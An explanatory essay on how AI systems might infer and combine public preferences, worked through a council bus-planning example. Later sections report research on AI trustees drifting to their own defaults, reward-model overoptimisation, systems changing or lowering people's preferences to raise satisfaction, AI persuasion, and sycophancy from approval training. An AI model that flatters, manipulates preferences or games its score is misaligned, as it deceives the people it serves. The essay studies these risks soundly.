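The evidence for the first half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks. The models' default views on these five issues matched the experts' in every case except one version of the question on genetically modified food. A model that replaced voters' views with its own would therefore also have moved towards the experts. To tell whether a model is using good judgement or imposing its own views, researchers would need to test it on issues where its default is wrong and see whether its trustee votes follow the evidence or the default.

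Some of the votes contradicted each other. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of all 100 voters, but when the wording changed, it voted to ban it on behalf of 97% of them. It also supported both higher and lower tariffs. The researchers suspect that this model was too weak to produce reliable scores, but Claude Haiku also supported both allowing and banning the food for most voters.

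There is also a problem with the formulas. The researchers weighed the present against the future in two ways, both using a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. One formula discounts scores for six successive five-year periods, and the other mixes a single short-term score with a single long-term score:

$$U(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^t u_t \qquad\qquad U(\alpha) = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

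A high $\alpha$ means caring more about the future in the discounting formula but more about the present in the mixing formula.

The two formulas can lead to different votes, as they do for Maria, another imaginary voter. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no universal healthcare at 75 and 50. With the mixing formula, a yes scores $70 - 15\alpha$ and a no scores $50 + 25\alpha$, so her trustee votes yes whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. If we instead treat the short term and long term as two successive periods and discount the second, a yes scores $55 + 70\alpha$ and a no scores $75 + 50\alpha$. Her trustee then votes no whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, where the two scores tie. The votes can differ because the mixing formula can give the future more weight than the present, or even all the weight, which the discounting formula never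 does.

The paper averages the results of both formulas at each value of $\alpha$ but doesn't state whether it reversed one of the scales first. Without that reversal, its "long-term" results combine far-sighted votes with short-sighted ones. The general drift towards the models' defaults is probably real, since it appears in all four models, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

A more basic difficulty is that the trustee scores what a policy would do for the voter, while voters often judge policies on other grounds. Margaret's belief in self-reliance may be a judgement about how everyone should live, of the kind Sagoff thought people make as citizens. A trustee that counts only her pension payments leaves out that judgement, which she might keep even after reading every fact about pensions. To find her informed preference, a designer would have to ask the model how she would vote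 if she understood the proposal, and then find a way to check the answer.

### Checking the estimates against people

GPT-4o invented Margaret and the other voters, so nobody can check the delegate's predictions, let alone whether the trustee served anyone's interests. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Newer models have also replaced all four that they tested. The larger model from each company shifted further towards its default on contested issues than the smaller one did, which is a reason to repeat the experiment on current models but not enough to predict the result.

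Of the three methods, only informing people and asking again produces answers from people who have had the information. It can also test the other methods. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared imputation with deliberative polling on the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affected individuals' opinions, and that many of these effects cancelled out in the total but left large shifts in collective opinion on a significant minority of issues. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates, which partly answers the confounding objection, because a deliberative poll informs people who hadn't chosen to inform themselves. There could still be a large error on any one issue.

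The council could run the same kind of test on an AI system. The council would choose 300 residents at random, have the system predict how each would vote on the night bus once informed, and seal the predictions. After the weekend, it would compare them with the residents' votes. A second random group, who received no briefing, would show how many people change their answers anyway. The council should check renters and owners separately, since a system could get the total right by overestimating support in one group and underestimating it in the other. It should also check how well the system predicts the votes of people who changed their minds, since a system could score well by repeating everyone's first answer.

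Suppose 44% of the 300 supported the night bus before the weekend and 52% supported it afterwards, whereas imputation had predicted 60%. The council would have learned that information increases support for the proposal, but only by half as much as predicted. It could reasonably use 52% as an estimate of what residents who stayed at home would think if they had taken part, but the margin of error would be about six points either way, so it still couldn't be sure of a majority.

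Nobody could test in a weekend whether universal healthcare will leave a voter better off in 30 years. The council could at least show residents the trustee's scores and reasons and ask whether they accept them. Fulay and colleagues recommend that future studies find out whether people endorse this kind of reasoning on their behalf once they understand the trade-offs. A real person like Margaret might agree with every figure, including the pension's score of 90 for her, and still vote against the pension.

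## Combining preferences: whose count, and for how much

Suppose a hundred people live along the main street and the council knows exactly what each of them wants. Ten would each pay $300 to keep the parking lane, and the other ninety would each pay $20 for the bus lane. If the council adds up the money, parking wins $3,000 to $1,800. If it counts residents, the bus lane wins 90 to 10. The residents are honest and well informed, so better information about them wouldn't settle which method the council should use.

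Counting how many people prefer each option ignores how strongly they prefer it. Elster (1986) explains that in the usual setting of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine preferences, an outside observer cannot compare the strength of different people's preferences. Measuring preferences in money and adding them up does allow that comparison, but it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

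### How the data set the weights

The council could also use behavioural records or a survey. Suppose each of the ten drivers parks on 250 days a year, and each of the other ninety takes the present slow bus 20 times a year. When the council sends out a survey, all ten drivers reply but only nine of the others do.

| What the council adds up | Parking | Bus lane |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $3,000 | $1,800 |
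| Heads | 10 | 90 |
| Trips in a year | 2,500 | 1,800 |
| Survey replies | 10 | 9 |

Measuring preferences in money gives more weight to people who have more of it. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If the ten earn $120,000 each and the ninety earn $40,000, each dollar from the ninety should then count three times as much, and the bus lane wins by $5,400 to $3,000. On this assumption, the bus lane wins whenever the ten earn more than about 1.67 times as much as the ninety (3,000 ÷ 1,800).

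Defenders of the unadjusted total can reply that the ten could pay each of the other ninety $20 and still be $1,200 better off between them. That is a good argument for keeping the parking if the ten actually pay, but otherwise the ninety lose. The US Department of Transportation avoids part of this problem by using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor.

Behavioural records give more weight to heavy users. A resident who gave up on the bus years ago adds nothing to the passenger count, so a bad service produces data that seem to justify neglecting it. Surveys give more weight to people who reply. A pollster can correct for this by giving some replies more weight than others, but only for traits she knows about, and only if the people who reply think like similar people who don't reply.

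Participation can be low even in a well-run process. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents divide 50,000 francs among local projects. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 of the 14,310 eligible people voted. A survey before the vote drew 3,593 people, and one after it drew 808.

Some people leave no data. Aarau opened its vote to immigrants and to children over 15, but a five-year-old can't fill in a ballot, and her parents can only guess what she will want when she can take the bus alone. People who aren't born yet have never said or chosen anything. Their wants may also depend on the decision, because a street with good buses will attract people who like buses. The council can include them only by acting as their trustee, for example by assuming they will want clean air and a way to get to work. It must also decide how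 much to count their gains. If it discounts the future by 3% a year, a benefit of $20 in thirty years counts as about $8 today.

### Averaging over people with different stakes

AI can speed up decisions on welfare claims, but it may wrongly reject more people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how they would trade speed against accuracy (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Nature Communications).

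In the first of three experiments, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI system that would be one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated their preference for each of 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. The figure was 5 points in a second experiment with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, a welfare benefit.

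Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the American experiment and 5.7 in the British one. Since only a fifth of the Americans were claimants, the overall American average was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that designed its system around that average would therefore come much closer to non-claimants' wishes than to claimants'.

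Non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted, so a government may not be able to rely on them to make allowances for claimants. The researchers asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would, and in Britain paid them three pence for each answer within five points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants or had claimed other benefits.

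In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising, because claimants are the ones who wait for the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't notice.

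The gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and the participants were online survey workers judging imaginary systems. The groups also answered slightly different questions: when giving their own views, claimants imagined their own application, while non-claimants imagined that of someone else in the city. Part of the gap may come from that difference. The same difference exists in real politics when most of the people voting on a service don't use it. The study shows that an average can hide the views of the people most affected, but it doesn't establish how much extra weight they should get, since taxpayers have a stake too.

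### Preferences about other people's lives

The non-claimants were expressing what the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called external preferences. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, Dworkin distinguished in 1977 between personal preferences, which concern what I do or get, and external preferences, which concern what other people do or get. He argued that a government that owes its citizens equal consideration should ignore external preferences, because including them counts some people twice.

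Suppose 48 of the hundred residents would use the bus lane and 42 would use the parking. The other ten would use neither, but they vote for the parking to spite the newcomers who live at the far end of the bus route. Parking wins by 52 to 48, although more people would use the bus lane. Friendly votes can also distort the result. If the ten liked the newcomers and voted for the bus lane on their behalf, the newcomers' wishes would count once through their own votes and again through their friends'.

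But a strict ban on external preferences would exclude many preferences that most people admire. The council would have to ignore a driver's support for the bus lane if it was for the sake of neighbours who can't drive. It would also have to ignore what parents want for their children and what anyone wants for future residents, who have nobody else to speak for them.

Harsanyi's filter was narrower and removed only hostile preferences. Goodin (2010) gives a reason for having some filter in *Laundering preferences*, an essay from Elster and Hylland's 1986 collection on social choice. A government that looks only at satisfaction can't distinguish between what a starving person gains from being fed and what he gains from indulging his sadism.

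Someone has to decide what the filter removes. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats political and moral preferences, altruistic and antisocial ones, and personal preferences based on external ones as separate problems. A resident might say that she prefers driving, which sounds personal, when her reason is that she doesn't want to sit beside the newcomers. Another might complain that the buses are noisy at night and object only to the noise. If an AI system sorts the residents' comments by motive, the outcome for the street depends on how it labels those ten people. Hostile residents would also soon learn to hide their motive by complaining about noise.

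Dworkin saw rights as a way around this difficulty, because they rule out certain results whatever the voters' motives. Someone has to choose the rights as well, but the people who write a constitution do this in public, and usually before anyone knows whom the rights will help in a particular dispute. That makes rights harder to abuse than a filter that an official can adjust after reading the comments.

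### AI votes for people who stay away

A government could also try to correct the weights by having AI vote for people who don't. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested this with data from Aarau and from American national elections. They found that the harm done by the AI's bad guesses depends heavily on how the votes are combined.

The standard rule for dividing a budget funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that is still affordable, and so on. Aarau instead used a method called equal shares. Each voter gets an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects she voted for, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose a hundred residents have $10,000 to spend, and AI votes for absent residents wrongly move eleven people from the two bus shelters to the crossing:

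| Project | Cost | True votes | Votes with AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bus shelter | $8,000 | 60 | 49 |
| Small bus shelter | $4,000 | 55 | 44 |
| Pedestrian crossing | $3,000 | 40 | 51 |

With the true votes, the standard rule funds the large shelter, which leaves too little money for anything else. With the errors included, it funds the crossing and the small shelter instead. Under equal shares, each resident has $100. With either set of votes, the supporters of the small shelter and the crossing can pay for their projects, but the large shelter's supporters can't.

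The pattern was similar in the real data. The language models matched individual voters 84.5% of the time in the two-option American elections, but by the same measure only about 6% of the time in the Aarau vote on 33 projects. Even so, the AI votes often produced much the same winners as the human votes. Agreement on the winners averaged 70% under equal shares and a related proportional rule, 31.6% higher than under the standard rule.

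Part of this advantage comes from funding more projects. Equal shares funded 17 in Aarau, where the standard rule would have funded seven. When Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winning projects, the advantage fell to 22.8%. They also removed voters with little political engagement, digital skill or trust in institutions, and replaced some of them with AI. The proportional rules then recovered more of the original result than the standard rule did, but by only about 7%.

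Even without AI votes, equal shares still chose 84% of the same projects when 80% of the voters were missing, because cheap projects need few supporters. This stability means that inaccurate AI votes do less harm, but also that accurate ones have less room to improve the result. The models in the test are now old, and newer ones may predict votes better, though digital twins have often been more accurate for some groups than for others. The "absent" voters in the test had also actually voted and described themselves in surveys, which most real non-voters have not done.

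When the same people vote on many decisions, absence can also make a minority miss its turn to win. Under majority voting, a group of three in a town of ten can lose every time. Perpetual voting rules prevent this by giving more weight to people who have been losing. In one of them, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each decision, but the winner's supporters also lose a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. Suppose seven residents always back buses and three always back parking. After buses win the first vote, each bus supporter's weight is $1 + 1 - 10/7 \approx 0.57$, while each parking supporter's is 2. Parking therefore wins the second vote by 6 to 4. But if two of the three parking supporters are ill that day, parking loses by 4 to 2.

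Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated absences like these. The absences led to longer losing streaks and more unequal influence. When an AI delegate voted in place of each absent person, most measures of fairness did not differ significantly from those with full turnout. The delegates learn each person's preferences from past votes, so they can stand in for a regular voter who is ill but not for someone who has never voted.

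### Standards instead of sums

A theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955 is the main theoretical argument for adding up preferences. Suppose that all the residents and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs about what will happen. Suppose also that the system prefers one option to another whenever all the residents do. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

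$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which are what the ten and the ninety disagree about. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which resident she would be should treat each possibility as equally likely. But equal weights mean little without a common scale for utility, since doubling one resident's utility numbers would double her influence.

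Tan and colleagues argue that when developers combine people's preferences, they often measure the wrong thing. Most users might say that they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but adding up their answers would measure only their enjoyment and leave out whether the model was fair to the writers. If most of the people rating a model's answers don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their ratings probably won't avoid it. Tan and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes be better to give copyright holders a veto, or to let the people most exposed to a harm judge it.

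Those remedies still combine preferences, but with different weights. The paper's larger proposal is that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road rather than calculate which driver's hurry matters most. Tan and colleagues also think that a single system trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences would need an impossible amount of computation and would concentrate power dangerously.

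For the town's traffic system, the standards might require a step-free route to the clinic, a last bus no earlier than the end of the hospital's evening shift, and published reasons for every change. The ten and the ninety could accept all of these without agreeing what a minute of anyone's time is worth. But the parking, the rush-hour lane and the all-day lane might all meet the standards, and the council would then have to choose among them by counting people or dollars again.

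If people can't agree, Tan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow the standards people would hypothetically agree to, or that each group could use its own system as long as that did little harm to others. Separate systems wouldn't resolve a disagreement about the main street, since the town has only one.

### Does agreement avoid the need to know preferences?

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI system might work out what people would agree to. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should live by terms they would accept in a fair negotiation. Since real negotiations are slow, the system would usually take a shortcut. It could apply an existing rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a case was unusual or the stakes were high.

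The researchers tried this on 240 invented cases, such as whether an AI agent should open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach her. Following rules produced the least text but often gave the wrong answer in hard cases. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method fell in between on both measures. However, the researchers defined the right answer as the one an ideal bargain would reach, so the success of simulated bargaining is not evidence that real people would accept the results.

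In one version of the theory, the ideal agreement is the arrangement $x$ with the highest Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with having no agreement. One advantage of the product over Harsanyi's sum is that doubling one resident's utility numbers doubles the product for every arrangement, so the same arrangement still comes out best.

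But using the formula requires knowing how much everybody gains. Suppose a rush-hour lane would cost each of the ten $60 and be worth $15 to each of the ninety. The ten would refuse it unless the others paid them. If gains are measured in dollars, the Nash product is highest when each of the ninety pays $7.50 and each of the ten receives $67.50, which leaves everyone $7.50 better off. An AI system can't find these payments without the $60 and the $15, the same kind of figures it would need to add up preferences.

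It also needs a list of the parties. If the drivers and the bus users each send one negotiator, the two sides split the total gain of $750 equally, so each driver gains $37.50 and each bus user about $4.17. The outcome also depends on what happens without a deal. If the default is an all-day bus lane, the ten drivers have to pay the ninety bus users for any hours of parking. A council that simulates the bargain has to choose both the parties and the default, and its choices favour some residents over others, just as weights do.

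A real negotiation requires the council to know much less. Each resident can accept or refuse an offer without telling anyone what it is worth to her, and she can raise an objection that no model included. But if all hundred must agree, any one of them can hold out for more money, and somebody still has to guess what the five-year-old would accept.

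## What happens when policy is optimised against a preference model

Suppose the council has a preference model that predicts residents' ratings of bus plans fairly well. Its officials used to draft three plans a year. An AI system can generate thousands, score them all with the model and recommend the one with the highest score. But the model may be much less accurate about that plan than about ordinary ones, because the search tends to pick plans that the model overrates. A plan can also change what residents want, and so how they judge the result.

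### Why the winner disappoints

Let a plan's score be its true value plus the model's error. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores and true values then have a correlation of 0.71, so the model is a useful guide. A plan can come top because it is good or because the model overrates it, and usually both are true of the winner. If $v$ is the true value and $s$ the score, then

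$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}\,s = \frac{s}{2}$$

On average, half of any high score is error. This table shows what the council should expect from the top plan:

| Plans searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

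A wider search finds better plans, but the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and actual value grows just as fast, because a larger pool contains larger errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this gap arises even when the estimates are unbiased, because the errors cancel out across all the plans, but selection favours plans whose value was overestimated.

The council can also make a plan worse through a series of amendments that each look like improvements. Suppose an amendment would make a plan worse by 1 point, and the model's error again has a standard deviation of 1 point. The amendment will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average error in those cases as 1.53 points, so the council would record an average gain of about half a point each time it accepted a loss of 1 point.

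### Goodhart's law

Selection error is one form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and treats selection error as the easiest to correct.

In the second, a pattern that holds for ordinary policies fails for extreme ones. In the third, the measure is correlated with what people want but doesn't cause it. Bus stops with flower boxes may have happier passengers because people who like their street plant flowers, in which case putting boxes everywhere would do little to make passengers happier. In the fourth, somebody games the measure, as residents do when they answer a survey strategically.

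Extreme policies can do the most damage, because the model's training data may include very few of them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a mathematical example that fits the main street. Let $t$ be the share of the kerb that the council gives to buses. Residents' satisfaction rises steadily from 0 to 10 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls back to 0 at $t = 1$, because ambulances need the last 1%. If the council fits a straight line through zero to data spread evenly over the whole range, the typical error is only about 0.6 points. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser picks $t = 1$, where the model predicts a satisfaction of 9.95 and the actual figure is 0. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from fitting a straight line.

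Selection error alone makes a council too optimistic, but plans with higher scores are still better on average as long as the errors aren't too extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that when errors are normally distributed, the link between score and true value weakens only slowly as the score rises. If a few errors are enormous, pushing the score higher can make the true value fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported such a fall when language models were optimised against a learned model of human preferences, so simple selection error can't have been the only problem.

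### A dispute over refugee placement

Governments already use predictions to choose among a huge number of possible ways to place refugees. An algorithm estimates each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then looks for the assignment of refugees to locations with the highest total chance. Earlier studies predicted employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and her co-authors object that these studies estimated the gains with the same kind of model that chose the assignments. They simulated an American system with 43 locations in which no assignment could beat a random one, and the usual method still estimated gains of about 60%.

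The models in such simulations can be accurate about the placements officials usually make but wrong about the ones an algorithm chooses. Suppose officials send nearly all refugees to city B, and educated refugees do better at work. Too few refugees live in city A to tell whether education helps everywhere or only in B. A common statistical technique splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The algorithm then sends less educated refugees to A, because the model wrongly predicts that their lack of education will matter less there.

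The refugee-matching researchers replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They looked at refugees whom an American agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gave more weight to the less likely placements. By this method, the estimated gain in employment was 14.2 percentage points, close to the model's own estimate of 13.2. They concluded that selection error had not produced their original result. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so the data are also consistent with a much smaller gain.

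A randomised trial in Switzerland gives a better answer. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases that the government assigned between 2020 and 2023. Placement officers received the algorithm's recommendation for half the cases and one that resembled the existing procedure for the rest, without knowing which was which. The algorithm raised the share of months that refugees spent in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%, a gain of about 10%.

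The gain is real but much smaller than the earlier predictions. Selection error may not explain the whole difference, because the Swiss algorithm had no data on education or work experience and had to respect strict quotas. It also had little effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed the labour market it was trained on. Employment is easy to check because the government can count who has a job, whereas a council that optimises for what residents want has no comparable record to check against.

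### When the policy changes the yardstick

Suppose the council can afford either a better bus service or a poster campaign telling residents that a town of this size can't expect more than one bus an hour. The posters leave the service as it is but lower people's standards. This table shows how satisfied residents would be, out of 10:

| | By their present standards | By the standards the campaign creates |
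|---|---|---|
| Improve the service | 6 | 10 |
| Run the campaign | 3 | 9 |

If the council scores an AI system on residents' later satisfaction, the system will choose the campaign. Residents would report 6 after a service improvement, judging by their present standards, and 9 after the campaign, judging by the new standards it gave them. Yet the improvement scores higher by either set of standards. The system errs by judging each option by a different set, and in this case the council could correct the error by using either set for both options. The campaign would create adaptive preferences, and no later satisfaction survey would reveal this.

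Fixing the standard is harder when the old and new preferences disagree about which option is better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four co-authors, analyses such cases. Write $\theta_t$ for a person's state of mind at time $t$, which determines how much she values the AI's action $a_t$. In simplified notation, a system could maximise any of these totals:

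$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad \text{current: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values each showing at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who values each at +100. A system that serves the preferences Bob holds at each turn will convert him if it has at least three turns, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero from leaving him alone. A system that serves his final preferences needs only one turn, because the converted Bob approves in hindsight.

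Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him a believer, and will steer him back to belief if he begins to doubt. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system serving his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

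Carroll and co-authors examine five other rules:

| Whose judgement the system follows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences he would have developed without the system | It can't help him improve on them, and may still push him away from them |
| His current preferences, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | It may be unable to do anything useful |
| His current preferences, looking only one step ahead | It chooses clickbait, which pleases him now and disappoints him later |
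| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it may still change him |
| Every set of preferences he could come to have, acting only if all of them favour it over inaction | Often nothing qualifies |

The last rule would let the council improve the buses, since that comes out better in both columns, but it would leave Bob alone whether he was a sceptic or a believer. These examples prove that each rule can fail, but not that it often does. They also assume that the designer knows every set of preferences a person might come to have. The real problem is harder because a real designer wouldn't know this.

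Any rule that compares policies with inaction is also hard for governments to apply. A council that already runs the buses has no inactive option, because keeping the old timetable also shapes what residents come to want. If the council treats the old timetable as inaction, a single possible future resident who prefers that timetable can block every change.

### Education and manipulation

The numbers could all stay the same if Bob's conspiracy theories were replaced with piano practice, which he hates at first and later loves. A system that has data only on how much he values each action therefore can't distinguish teaching from manipulation. It also needs data on how the change came about.

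One test is whether the method would work just as well if the message were false. A leaflet advertising frequent buses will have a lasting effect on how people travel only if the buses come, whereas a frightening poster about crime on buses may work whatever the crime rate is. Another test is whether the method would still work if people were told its purpose. The council could add to its posters, "We are running this campaign because it costs less than running more buses." If residents would then stop lowering their standards, the campaign relied on hiding its purpose.

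Neither test is decisive. Some advertising works on people who know what it is for, and a leaflet containing only true statements can mislead by leaving out the evening gap in the timetable. But the tests explain why we can't classify a message by its content alone. If the council has no money for more buses and publishes its accounts, telling residents to expect one bus an hour is information, even though it lowers their standards.

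A person's approval also counts for more if she gives it before her preferences change. Bob can sign up for piano lessons knowing that they will change his tastes. Bob's approval of the conspiracy theories after his conversion is much weaker evidence, because the conversion produced it.

### How well AI persuades

AI systems can now change people's views more effectively than skilled human persuaders, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people's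 ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A council that asks residents whether they found its chatbot informative therefore won't learn whether the chatbot taught or misled them.

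The AI could change behaviour too. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The council might therefore get a much more favourable result by surveying residents on the day of the conversation than by waiting until the following year.

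Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can change people's preferences. They don't show that governments use it this way, or that a government could shift the preferences of a whole population, most of whom would never agree to a 14-minute conversation about buses. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, so their experiments don't test whether a system meant to satisfy residents would learn to persuade them because that costs less than providing buses.

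### Flattery from training on approval

A system can learn to influence people's judgements without anyone telling it to. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. Flattery can raise these scores. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of comparison data from the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

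It also describes a test in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from either side, the models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. Flattery can also get past a developer's checks and reach the public. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

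Training on approval is probably not the only cause of flattery. Some researchers found flattery in models before this stage of training, though the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models. Researchers who compared 17 models concluded that training for alignment increased flattery, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a change to training on approval that prevents a model from agreeing with users more than it did beforehand.

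This evidence concerns conversations, so it doesn't show that a system scoring bus plans would flatter anyone. The risk is greater if the same system explains the plans to residents and learns from their ratings of the explanations. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reports that users reliably trigger flattery by simply stating an opinion, while claiming to be an expert makes almost no difference. If an official such as the mayor tells an AI adviser that she likes the bus lane and then asks whether residents do, it may tell her they do even if they don't.

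### Policies that produce their own evidence

A policy shapes what people do, and the council may then use their behaviour to train the next version of the model. Suppose 10 buses a day carry 200 passengers, and ridership falls by 25 for each bus the council removes, because people who can't get home by bus don't use it for the outward trip either. The model recommends one bus for every 25 daily passengers in the previous year. In the first year, the council cuts the service to 8 buses, and ridership falls to 150. The model then recommends 6 buses, then 4, then 2, and after five years there are none.

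The passenger counts were correct every year, and each seemed to confirm that residents were losing interest in buses. Updating the model with new data made matters worse, because the data reflected the effects of the cuts. Carroll and co-authors identify a similar problem with changes in what people want. Retraining on Bob's latest preferences won't steer him away from conspiracy theories, because now that he believes them, he will ask for more.

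The loop also removes the evidence that could correct it. Once the council stops running evening buses, it collects no data on who would take them, so the model's estimate of demand is a guess. An optimiser may then exploit the error in that guess, as it did with the refugees in city A. Testing how well the model predicts present behaviour won't reveal the error, because hardly anyone in the data has a choice that could show the model is wrong.

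### Remedies

The council can correct for selection error by reducing each score according to how uncertain it is. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine an estimate with prior expectations. Suppose true values again have a variance of 1. A familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and an untried one scores 4 with an error variance of 4. By the earlier formula, the council should expect 2.4 from the familiar plan and 0.8 from the untried one. If all the scores were equally uncertain, the correction would lower the council's expectations but not change its choice.

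This works only if the council knows roughly how large the errors are, and it would have had no warning of them from the straight line for the kerb. The council can also be uncertain about which preferences to serve. It could score each plan with separate models of what residents say they want, what they do and what they would want if informed, and look for a plan that scores acceptably on all three. That guards against a mistake in any one model, but there may be no such plan, and the models may share an error.

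Limits on influence address a different problem, which is that the system can change people's preferences. The simplest limit is to let it choose services but not messages such as the poster campaign. However, services also change people's tastes, and a ban on all attempts to change minds would prevent a council from even publishing a timetable. Making the system look only a month ahead would discourage slow campaigns, but it might favour a week of free rides just before the survey. According to Carroll and co-authors, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

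The best protection against selection error is to measure again, because new answers don't share the errors that made a plan win. The council could try the winning plan and then survey a new random sample of residents, whose answers the system had not used. In the first example, it would find a value of about 1.8, not 3.5. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that correcting the estimate does not by itself produce a better policy, so the council may still have to look for one.

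But a new survey wouldn't expose the effect of the poster campaign, because residents who had seen the posters would rate the service 9. The council also needs to ask residents who haven't seen them, who would rate the same service 3, and to check facts that posters can't change, such as waiting times. It should repeat the survey months later, when some of the persuasion may have worn off. The council could also keep a full service on a few randomly chosen routes so that it doesn't misread the passenger counts, as the Swiss trial kept a group of refugees whom the algorithm didn't place. People on the other routes might reasonably complain that this was unfair.

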